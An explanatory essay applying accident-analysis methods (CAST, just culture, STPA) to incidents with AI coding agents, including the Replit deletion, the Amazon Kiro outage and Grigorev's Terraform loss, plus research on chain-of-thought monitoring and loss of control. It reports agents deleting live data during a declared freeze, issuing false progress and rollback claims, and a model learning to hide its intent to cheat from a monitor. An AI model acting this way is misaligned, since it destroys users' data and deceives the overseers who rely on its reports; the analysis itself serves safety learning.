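In the control structure, Lemkin, the user, was at the same level as the platform and above the agent. He could type instructions and start a rollback but, according to SaaStr, had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent sent commands through the platform to the database, the controlled process at the bottom, and received the results.

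Most of Lemkin's feedback came as messages from the agent. He could also look at the app, but the agent had been filling it with invented data, so the app was not an independent check either.

In the abstract of the original STAMP paper, Leveson called for a "less subjective understanding" of why accidents occur, but choosing where to draw the boundary of the control structure is still a matter of judgement. The structure here leaves out the company that trained the language model. Including it would raise questions about training that can't be answered from the public record on Replit.

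### What each controller did and believed

In the third step, the analyst identifies what each controller was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, and why the action made sense at the time. Henderson's summary warns that phrases such as "should have" and "if only" are signs of hindsight bias. The database needs little analysis. It carried out a command from a program that had permission to give it, and the stored checkpoints later restored the data.

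The agent was responsible for building what Lemkin asked for within the limits he set. Its two unsafe actions were running a destructive command during the freeze and reporting that a rollback was impossible. In STAMP, a "belief" can be any information a controller acts on. For a language model, that means the text in its prompt and whatever it retains from training, which investigators cannot read directly.

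The agent's own explanation that it panicked is weak evidence, as was the agent's explanation at PocketOS. The empty query results are more informative, because they might have led the agent to treat the database as already empty or broken, and a destructive command as a repair. Only the full session log could confirm this inference.

The false statement about the rollback has a better-documented cause. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. This explains why the agent lacked the right answer, but not why it confidently gave a wrong one instead of saying that it didn't know.

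Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an incident from the same month in which a wrong process model is easier to see. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had succeeded. It moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. The feedback was accurate but could not correct the agent's process model, because a successful move would also have left the old folder empty.

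**The platform** was responsible for letting only permitted changes reach live data, and its unsafe action was executing the deletion. According to SaaStr's account, enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". This implies, though Replit has not put it this way, that the platform's process model had no "frozen" state, so the software handled a frozen project like any other and gave the agent the same permissions.

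Lemkin, the user, was responsible for deciding when the data could change and for approving any exceptions. His unsafe action was to keep working with an agent that could alter live data while relying on a typed instruction to restrain it. He believed that development and live use had separate databases. This was reasonable, since separating them is standard practice among developers, but they shared one database.

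Lemkin also believed for a while that the data was gone. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. But the passage limited the rollback to the "development environment", so it may not have reassured someone who had just lost a production database. It is harder to explain why Lemkin trusted the agent about recovery after catching it in false reports. The most likely explanation is that he did everything else through the chat. With hindsight, he told Fortune, "I would have challenged that."

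**Replit's management** was responsible for designing a platform that suited the way customers used it, and for telling them what the design assumed. Its unsafe action was to provide one database for both development and live use. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a shared database made changes simpler but added some risk when an app went live. Some customers already knew about the risk. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user asked how to avoid overwriting live data, and another replied that Replit did not directly allow separate databases.

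Management's beliefs about that risk can only be inferred. Lemkin mentioned on 19 July that Replit was already promising improvements, and the company had separate databases in beta within days, so it had probably started the work before the deletion. The reason it had not finished sooner is unknown. Commercial pressure is an obvious possible reason, as Lemkin put Replit's annual revenue at over $100 million, but no public statement shows that it played a part.

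### Flaws in the structure as a whole

The fourth step is to look for weaknesses that no single controller accounts for. The clearest example is the freeze, a safety constraint that Lemkin had stated repeatedly but nothing enforced. The platform could not enforce it, and Lemkin had no control that would withdraw the agent's access. Compliance therefore depended on the agent, the component the freeze was supposed to restrain. In the reactor example, the equivalent would be an instruction to keep the catalyst valve shut when nobody has the means to close it. The second violation, on 20 July, supports this reading, because the freeze failed again even though Lemkin was watching for violations and the episode was public.

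Lemkin's feedback had the same defect. A controller needs to observe the process independently of whatever it is trying to control, but Lemkin learned about the state of the code, the tests and the backups mostly from the agent. Similarly, a thermostat that got its temperature readings from the heater would work only while those readings were accurate, and would give no warning when they weren't. The false reports before the deletion and the false statement about the rollback were therefore the same kind of failure. In both cases, the agent's message was wrong and the control structure contained little that would correct it.

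Another problem was that Lemkin did not know Replit's shared database was unsuited to real business records. The design was tolerable for a prototype but became dangerous when he put those records in it. Leveson argues in her book that manufacturers should tell operators what conditions of use their safety analysis assumed. The record doesn't show whether anyone at Replit was responsible for noticing that customers had moved from prototypes to live businesses.

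A reader of Lemkin's first post would conclude that the agent broke a rule and lied about it. A CAST analysis is compatible with both conclusions, but it also includes the flaw in Replit's design, which relied on the agent alone to follow the rule and report what it had done. That design would have been poor even with a much better model.

### Recommendations and what Replit changed

The last step is a programme of changes, each with someone responsible for it and a way to check whether it worked. Replit's response covers much of what the analysis would recommend. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses Replit's posts, and SaaStr's account describe four changes.

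| Replit's change | What it corrects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent can't directly alter live data | Changes of structure still reach live data when the user publishes |
| Restoring code, conversation and database together | Recovery is simpler and more complete | The user has to know that recovery is possible |
| Documentation for the agent | One source of the false rollback statement | The user may still depend on the agent for the answer |
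| Chat-only mode | The user can plan without risking changes | SaaStr doubts that it truly enforces a freeze |

Separating the databases is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, but it leaves a narrower route to the same loss. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but publishing applies structural changes from development to it, including deleted columns and tables. An agent could delete a table during development, and the user could then delete it from the live database by clicking "publish". Thom describes a design meant to need as little from the user as possible, which gave Replit a reason to automate this step. The platform should at least list what publishing will delete, using the databases themselves rather than the agent's summary.

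Two further recommendations follow from the constraints. A freeze should be a platform setting that removes the agent's write permission, so that it holds whatever the agent does. Information about recovery should also come from the platform, because better documentation would make the agent's answers more accurate but still leave the user without a second source. Vanlightly similarly argues that an agent that causes damage because it misunderstands its environment may be unable to repair the damage for the same reason.

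Replit could follow up simply by turning on a freeze in a test project after each release, instructing the agent to make a change, and checking that the platform blocks the change.

### A hundred incidents and a medical risk score

The Replit deletion alone is weak evidence that CAST suits AI. The broadest test of CAST on AI incidents so far is *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, by Walsh and Schulker (2025) of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They took 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and focused on those where an AI system caused or nearly caused tangible harm. They sorted the cases into seven types of loss and 14 hazards.

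The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from AI systems that move, and a frequent cause was failing to keep a minimum distance from something. Losses of freedom, income or benefits were also common. They came mostly from systems that help make decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the hazard was an undeserved sanction or a withheld benefit. Walsh and Schulker concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, although the unsafe actions and the remedies might be. This suggests that methods from older industries may carry over. The counts are a poor measure of how often each kind of harm happens, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

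Walsh and Schulker then carried out a full CAST analysis of one case. A health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for an extra-care programme with limited places. The model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

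The engineers had trained the model on insurance claims to predict future costs, and treated cost as a measure of medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their claims were low and the model underestimated how ill they were. The model predicted costs as it was trained to, so this is another accident of the kind Leveson describes, in which no part failed.

The analysis then covers the administrators, engineers and doctors around the model, none of whom received feedback on how it was performing in use. The administrators approved a model whose workings they could not inspect. The engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context and no better measure of need. The doctors trusted the score and showed a similar bias in their own decisions. Letting doctors make the final decision would therefore help only if they did not share the model's bias. Walsh and Schulker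 conclude more generally that having a human in the loop does not remove the risk.

The medical score had no part in reporting on its own performance, so a retrospective study of patients could expose the problem. Replit's agent, however, wrote the tests, the data and the progress reports. An investigator can still draw the same control structure for both cases, but when an agent is involved, the investigator must also check whether the agent can write to each feedback channel.

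### Long lists and priorities

Walsh and Schulker end with four unranked recommendations: involve medical experts and more diverse panels, predict something closer to need, publish anonymised results, and consider other ways of dividing decisions between doctors and the model. The lack of ranking points to a practical objection to CAST. If every controller contributed to an accident, the investigator ends up with a long list of flaws, and a manager with a limited budget can't tell where to start. Henderson concedes that root cause analysis, which looks for a single straightforward cause, tends to make a response easier to devise.

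*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), by a Google engineer, compares the two methods on one incident. Google Maps began showing "(balance)" beside the names of some American cities after it imported Census data that listed Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)". A root cause analysis found that the checking tool could not detect wrong names and that no policy specified which states to sample. It proposed seven actions, such as flagging unusual characters.

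CAST also identified what the people involved believed. The team that imported the data thought its existing policy would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been uniform and it had never imported Census data on cities. The engineers were slow to reverse the import because they thought it unnecessary, and it was unclear whether they or the import team should decide. Knowing why the import team trusted its policy might help with the next unfamiliar dataset, but a rule about unusual characters would not. However, Barroso was arguing for CAST, and the evidence comes from one incident rather than a controlled comparison.

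Barroso also explains that investigators often settle on a particular root cause because it is familiar and simple, or convenient for the organisation, and because something can be done about it. A single cause is therefore easy to act on partly because investigators chose it for that reason.

Older methods can produce much longer lists. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant analysed with HAZOP, a traditional hazard analysis technique that looks for deviations from normal operation. Experienced specialists listed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve to close, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. So CAST is not unusual in producing lists, but that does not make a CAST list easier to use.

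The fifth step includes setting priorities, schedules and budgets. Leveson suggests starting with systemic causes, because removing them prevents the widest range of accidents. That guidance works poorly for Replit's first week after the deletion. The systemic flaw was probably that nobody was checking whether the design still suited its users, and correcting that could take months. Separating the databases is a narrower change, but it would have prevented this deletion by itself.

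A more useful ranking would favor changes that enforce a constraint without relying on the agent's obedience or reports. Separate databases would come first, then a freeze enforced by the platform, then recovery information from the platform, and finally better documentation for the agent. CAST supplies the information for this ranking but not the ranking itself, so the objection is partly right.

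A root cause analysis might well have identified the shared database as the cause and led Replit to the same first repair. It would also have been quicker, which is an advantage for a small company. But an investigator who stopped there would have had no reason to examine the agent's false statement about the rollback, and the next user to lose data would still have had to ask the agent whether the data could be recovered.

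## The Amazon Kiro outage and just culture

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in one part of mainland China. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had been using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. When the outage became public two months later, news reports pointed to the agent, while Amazon cited "user error". Just culture protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for reckless conduct. It addresses disputes like this one, but is harder to apply when an AI agent took the action and the company assigning blame also sells the agent.

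### The outage and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

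In its reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected only one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", in comments quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

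Amazon and the newspaper agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters, accepts that an AI tool was involved and says that the engineer had more permissions than expected. In its post, Amazon calls the outage "brief" but gives no duration, and it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The duration and the claim that Kiro chose the deletion therefore rest on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

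Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. So a second event did happen, and the dispute is only about whether it affected AWS. Too little is known about the event to count it as a second case.

It is less clear who approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before taking any action. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Both accounts could be true. The engineer may have turned off the authorisation requests, or may have seen a request to delete the environment and approved it. AWS wrote an internal report that might settle this but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS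 issues blamed on AI tools*, never shared it publicly.

### What "user error" leaves out

"User error" and "misconfigured access controls" are slightly different explanations. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that AWS lets a person or program take on, and the person using it may not have set it up. In James Reason's terms, the overly broad role was a latent condition. By calling the outage user error, Amazon attributed it to the person using the role rather than to whoever configured it.

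Amazon is right that the role would have let a person do the same damage. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the error, an AI agent did. That is true, but it matters more whether an engineer with the same role and problem would have been as likely to delete the environment. Engineers often rebuild test environments from scratch, but most would hesitate to do that to a system customers were using. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

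If the Financial Times is right about approvals, a change made by hand would normally have needed a second person's approval. The AI tool's involvement would then have been more than a coincidence, because the tool gave engineers a way around the usual check. But AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" only after the outage, which suggests that the check hadn't applied everywhere before. The Decoder rightly argues that this timing is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. A second reviewer would probably have caught the error, so the lack of review was also a missing barrier.

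### The substitution test

Reason described just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. An organisation learns about its near misses mainly from the people who were there, and they will keep quiet if they expect punishment. A complete amnesty would also fail, because staff would lose confidence in a system that ignored obviously reckless behaviour. Since the 1970s, American aviation has used a compromise in which a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

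The organisation then needs a way to tell honest error from misconduct. In Reason's procedure, the investigator first asks whether the person meant to cause harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a workable rule. If none of these applies, the investigator uses the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. The test is whether someone else with similar training and experience would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. Reason also suggested asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same. If they couldn't, there is little point in punishing anyone, since the next person in the job would probably make the same mistake.

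The AWS engineer would probably pass, based on the public evidence. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, no second person had to agree, and a senior colleague thought such outages were foreseeable. According to Engadget, Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. If the engineer saw a request and approved it, that would have been normal too. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, more than 86% of testers let a plainly dangerous command through.

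That verdict is provisional because the test depends on what the engineer saw and believed, which no public account includes. It also clears only the engineer. If most people in the same job would have done the same dangerous thing, the investigator has to ask who made it normal practice.

### Grigorev's deletion and Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose approach many hospitals have adopted, divides conduct into three kinds and recommends a different response to each. Human error is an inadvertent slip or mistake, and the employer should console the person. At-risk behaviour is a risky choice by someone who doesn't recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever rewarded the shortcut. Reckless conduct is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it deserves discipline. The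 response depends on the choice the person made, not on how much damage followed.

An accident in February 2026 shows how this works. Alexey Grigorev, the person responsible, runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. His unusually frank account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes how Claude Code destroyed the live systems behind the courses, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

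Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the course platform's setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled expecting five or six new items and seeing about a hundred. The agent was already creating them because he was running it with permission checks off.

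Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked the archive, and the full list of live systems replaced the list of duplicates. He didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, as a cleaner way to finish the job. He thought this sounded logical and let the agent run it.

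The command deleted the database, the servers' private network and the automated backups. To get a quick response from AWS, Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS support found a copy of the database that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

Leaving the state file behind was human error. Sharing one setup to save a few dollars and turning off the permission checks were at-risk behaviour, because he accepted more danger than he realised for a small benefit. Letting the destroy command run was a mistake rather than recklessness if he believed the list contained only duplicates. His interview supports this, since he says he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him what it planned to delete. His original post mentions only the instruction to delete the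 duplicates, so the interview account may be partly misremembered.

Whether Grigorev consciously disregarded a serious risk depends partly on who is judging. A stricter judge could say he did, because he teaches Terraform and kept letting the agent run commands right after seeing from the hundred unexpected items that something was wrong.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker's main objection to such schemes in *Just Culture* (2007) is that they treat recklessness as something an investigator can find in an act. Dekker argues that people decide what counts as reckless, and that a manager, a prosecutor and a colleague may decide differently. They also judge after the event, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. An organisation should therefore ask who has the authority to decide what was reckless, and whether those people understand the work and have a stake in the decision.

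Amazon had a considerable stake in the Kiro case, since it employed the engineer, ran the service that failed and sold the agent to other companies. In its reply, Amazon attributed the outage to user error. That may be accurate, but a reader has little reason to accept it on Amazon's word alone.

Under Dekker's restorative alternative, an organisation asks who has been hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need, rather than which rule someone broke and what they deserve. For the person involved, accountability means giving a full account and helping to repair the damage. Mersey Care, a health trust in the Liverpool area, adopted the approach in 2016. A study that Dekker co-wrote reported fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events afterwards. The results are encouraging, but they come from one trust and can't show that the policy caused the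 change.

These questions suit agent accidents well, partly because they don't require anyone to classify the agent's state of mind. After the PocketOS deletion, the rental firms needed their bookings, and Jer Crane spent Saturday helping to reconstruct them. The firms also needed to know whether they would get the data back, which only Railway could find out. At AWS, where no customer had complained, the engineer may have had the most to lose.

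But an organisation that asks restorative questions still has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Someone has to decide whether an engineer should keep access to live systems, and even a sympathetic organisation will treat deliberate sabotage differently from a mistake. Dekker's argument about who should make such decisions is more persuasive than his argument for doing without them.

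### Blameless postmortems

Software companies adopted much of this thinking in "blameless postmortems", which are written reviews of incidents. John Allspaw's *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), an influential account of the practice at the online marketplace Etsy, explains that engineers should be able to describe what they did, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Reviewers start from the premise that the action made sense to the person at the time. They record who did what, because the review would be useless without it, but they don't judge anyone's character.

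Amazon has its own version, Correction of Error. AWS writes on its operations blog that the process is not for assigning blame or punishing employees, because people do less of whatever they are penalized for. AWS's guidance for customers, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, warns against identifying only human error without adding training or automation that could prevent it.

The public explanation of the Kiro outage looks a lot like what that advice warns against, though the repairs don't, since AWS added peer review and staff training. The statement was a rebuttal to a newspaper, not a postmortem, and the internal review may have been exemplary. But AWS engineers could also read the statement and see how the company might describe their next mistake in public.

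Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, objects even to the name of Amazon's process. In *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), he argues that reviewers who look for errors will miss accidents in which parts of a system interact unexpectedly. Grigorev's case supports this. Unpacking an archive and deleting a list of duplicates are each harmless alone, but unpacking the archive changed what the deletion would remove.

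In an earlier Surfing Complexity post, *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein discusses a write-up that showed faulty code but not what its programmer had been thinking. Without that explanation, readers tend to assume the programmer was sloppy. Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error" but likewise never explained why letting Kiro proceed had seemed reasonable.

### Amazon, Crane and Grigorev

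Amazon blamed a setting that a person had configured, and Crane blamed the agent and its vendors. Grigorev blamed himself, writing "This incident was my fault" and telling Rootly that he didn't think Claude was to blame. All three accounts contain some truth, and each reflects its speaker's position. Amazon had a product to defend, Crane had customers who had just lost their bookings, and Grigorev worked alone, with no employer to discipline him.

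His account is the most useful of the three to other engineers. It includes the warning he ignored, the savings that tempted him and the moment when he could have stopped the agent. Besides resolving to be more careful, he turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program now restores the latest backup and checks that the database works. He says in the post that he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

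People who blame themselves may also fail to push for design changes. Grigorev was surprised to learn that deleting the database also deleted its automated backups, much as deleting a volume did at Railway. "I don't know who decided that was a good idea," he told Rootly, but he changed his own setup and didn't press AWS to change its design. Crane wrote an angry post with far less about the customer's own mistakes, yet Railway changed its API within days, which protected every other customer. Public blame can therefore lead to a fix that an admission of fault would not, at least when it reaches a company that controls the design.

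### Distancing through differencing

Frank accounts of accidents help only those readers who see themselves in the story. One reader asked Grigorev whether he had also written a post after accidentally wiping a server, and another suggested that he should have stopped digging sooner. Others thanked him. Crane's post also drew plenty of mockery, and Hochstein responded on Surfing Complexity with the essay *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* (2026). To "flip the bozo bit" on someone is to decide that they are a fool and stop listening to them. Hochstein argues that people do this to whole companies after an accident, and so learn nothing from the accident.

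Richard Cook and David Woods's *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006) names the tendency to dismiss an accident's lessons because the people involved seem different. Its main case is a chemical fire during maintenance at a high-technology plant in the United States. The American staff knew that the company had already had a similar fire at an overseas plant, but they thought it had nothing to teach them because they considered the overseas workers less skilled, less motivated and less careful. After the American fire, workers in the same area of the same plant blamed it on the lower skills of another shift.

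People who hear about an agent accident can tell themselves that their own setup differs in even more ways, such as a newer model, a different harness or a better prompt. The word "rogue" makes this easier because it implies that the defect belongs to one agent. But a company that uses another model may still keep its backups where a single command can delete them, as both PocketOS and Grigorev did.

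Some differences do matter, but Hochstein's essay gives little guidance on how to recognise them. A firm can fairly say that Grigorev's accident would have gone differently there if it keeps its live systems in a separate account, out of the agent's reach, but not if its staff are merely more careful, since Grigorev was experienced and thought he was in control. A firm can test a supposed difference by following the accident step by step and finding the point at which that difference would have interrupted it.

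### Whether just culture can cover an agent

Just culture protects people because fear stops them from reporting mistakes. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and its harness can record every command whether or not the agent reports it. Investigators can therefore call an agent's action unsafe, and take away its access, without worrying that it will hide the next mistake. They can also apply the substitution test literally, by running the same task again with another model.

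However, penalising disclosure during training can reduce disclosure in a model, even if the model feels no fear. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing this down. Another OpenAI paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), tested something close to immunity for reporting. The model answered a question and then wrote a separate account of any rules it had broken. Training rewarded that account only for honesty, and an admission did not lower the score for the original answer. The model often admitted misconduct that its answer had concealed, and training improved its honesty modestly. The parallel with pilots applies to the company that trains a model, since a firm that only rents an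 agent can't offer it this kind of immunity.

Fear of blame is more likely to keep the people around the agent from sharing what they know than to affect the agent itself. A log can show that someone turned off the permission prompts, but not that they did so after approving fifty harmless commands, or because their team was behind on a usage target. Nobody has shown that Amazon's target influenced the engineer in December. The engineer is one of the few people who would know, and a public finding of user error gives them little encouragement to say whether it did.

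Blaming the agent may save an engineer's job, but it also spares the managers who decided that the agent should inherit an engineer's permissions and the vendor that chose its defaults. Blaming the nearest person can spare them too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how operators take the blame for automated systems over which they had limited control. Elish named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The AWS engineer fits the description fairly well, having used a role with broader permissions than expected and a tool that the company wanted its staff to use.

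### Blamelessness and liability

Some people have the opposite worry, that a blameless review lets the companies that build or deploy agents escape responsibility. Reason and Marx were mostly concerned with nurses, pilots and mechanics, who had little say over the conditions they worked in. A company that designs an agent, chooses its default settings and profits from its use has far more control. If the company is also protected from blame, its customers bear the losses. A long list of contributing causes can make this worse, because each company involved can blame the others.

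Hochstein's essay takes the blameless attitude too far. He calls "they should have known" incoherent, and asks how anyone can blame a person for not knowing something. Negligence law routinely blames people for not knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have found out. That standard would be harsh for an engineer in the middle of a task, but it is much less harsh to expect a cloud company to know what its own delete command does to backups.

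Aviation shows that learning and liability can coexist. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent the next one, and the law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. After the Kiro outage, by contrast, Amazon investigated itself, kept the report private and published its own conclusion.

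Employment law offers another way to separate the two. In many countries, an employer must compensate people harmed by an employee's negligence at work, whether or not it disciplines the employee. A firm can therefore run a blameless review for its engineers and still pay for the damage. Lawsuits make companies more guarded about what they publish, and the suits against OpenAI over its agents may well do the same. This is a reason to protect honest reports, as aviation does, rather than to excuse the company.

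Deciding who should pay is harder when the agent, the harness and the database come from different companies. A rental firm that lost a day's business in April could reasonably seek compensation from PocketOS. PocketOS would then have to recover the money from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic, but software suppliers commonly limit their liability in their contracts. Each company therefore has a financial reason to describe the accident as somebody else's error.

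## Hazard analysis of a coding agent before any accident

The PocketOS, Replit and Kiro cases all begin with something that had already gone wrong, but safety engineers can apply much of the same thinking before a system has had a serious accident. They do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on the same theory as CAST, called STAMP. An analyst draws the same control loops and uses them to work out how a loss could happen.

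*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. The researchers based the company on safety frameworks and risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published, on Californian and European law, and on some assumptions of their own. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards, in which people review the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, other software monitors the agent, some agents run in a sandbox, and employees can report worrying behaviour.

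They wanted to find out how such a company could still lose control, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition covers both an agent with goals of its own and one that works faster than anyone can check.

The researchers decided not to estimate the probability of this outcome. Analysts estimating the probability of a cyberattack can split it into standard steps and draw on decades of data about them. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps, and no catastrophic case has yet happened from which to estimate a rate.

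### Losses and hazards

The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders could not accept. Carlucci and colleagues listed six such losses for the company: loss of intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over its infrastructure and code. They concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of control over infrastructure and code.

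The analyst then lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a radioactive release kills anyone may depend on the wind and how close the nearest city is. The engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard.

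The analysis covers eight hazards at the company. In one, the agent has more permissions than its task needs, as the agent at PocketOS did. In another, it acts too fast for people to notice and intervene. In the hazard that Carlucci and colleagues use as their main example, the company's safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works. A company could get into this state by upgrading to a model with abilities that nobody had in mind when setting its permissions, and could remain in it for months without losing anything.

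Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here, the basic constraint is that the safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. If they don't, a further constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. If the mismatch has already caused a loss, the company must stop the model, audit everything it did during the mismatch and repair the damage. Before restarting the model, the company must test the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

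These constraints are hard to enforce because the company can detect a mismatch only if it knows what the model can do, and the researchers do not specify how it would find this out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025, describes two ways people could underestimate a model. New abilities that nobody tested for may emerge, or the model may perform below its real ability during the tests.

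### The control structure and its commands

The analyst next draws the control structure. In this example, a safety and security team at the top oversees both the engineers and the agent. The engineers give the agent instructions and set its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands that change the codebase, which is the controlled process at the bottom. Both the team and the engineers can stop the agent, and the team can also replace the agent's output with a response from a more trusted model.

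Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in such a diagram shows only that a controller can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it. This warning applies well to AI agents such as Replit's. The diagram would show Lemkin's typed instruction to freeze as an arrow from user to agent, and an analyst would then have to ask what happens when the agent ignores it.

In the third step, the analyst examines each command for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA's term for these is unsafe control actions, and there are four kinds. The table shows them for the handbook's example, the automatic brakes on an aircraft, and for the safety team's command to stop an agent.

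| Why the command is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | No braking after landing | The agent produces harmful output and the team does not stop it |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | Braking during a normal take-off | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
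| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed enough | No entry |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, since braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off. The analyst records an unsafe command even if another safeguard might prevent the harm. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the analyst must keep "no braking after landing" on the list even though the pilots could brake by hand.

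Carlucci and colleagues left the last cell empty, presumably because stopping an agent is a single act with no duration. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) fills in the corresponding cell in its analysis of a similar company. There, the command shuts down the whole deployment, and it becomes unsafe if the shutdown continues after staff have investigated and dealt with the problem.

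The June study gives two reasons why stopping an agent that is behaving normally might do harm. First, the agent may be halfway through a task that destroys something and then rebuilds it. The Financial Times described Kiro's plan as deleting the AWS environment and recreating it. If someone had stopped Kiro between those steps, the engineers would have been left without an environment. Second, a false alarm makes people less willing to send or obey the next stop command, which may be necessary.

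### A stop command that comes too late

In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe one might not work. The analyst looks for causes in four places in the control loop. The controller may decide badly despite accurate feedback. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing. The command may never reach the process, or the process may receive it and not respond as expected.

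Carlucci and colleagues give most attention to the stop command that comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. Their table links it to four general causes:

- The safety team recognises the problem, but company procedure requires an approval that takes too long.
- A warning exists, but it gets delayed or lost on its way to the team.
- The warning arrives among so many routine messages that nobody picks it out in time.
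- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output, so stopping the agent no longer contains it.

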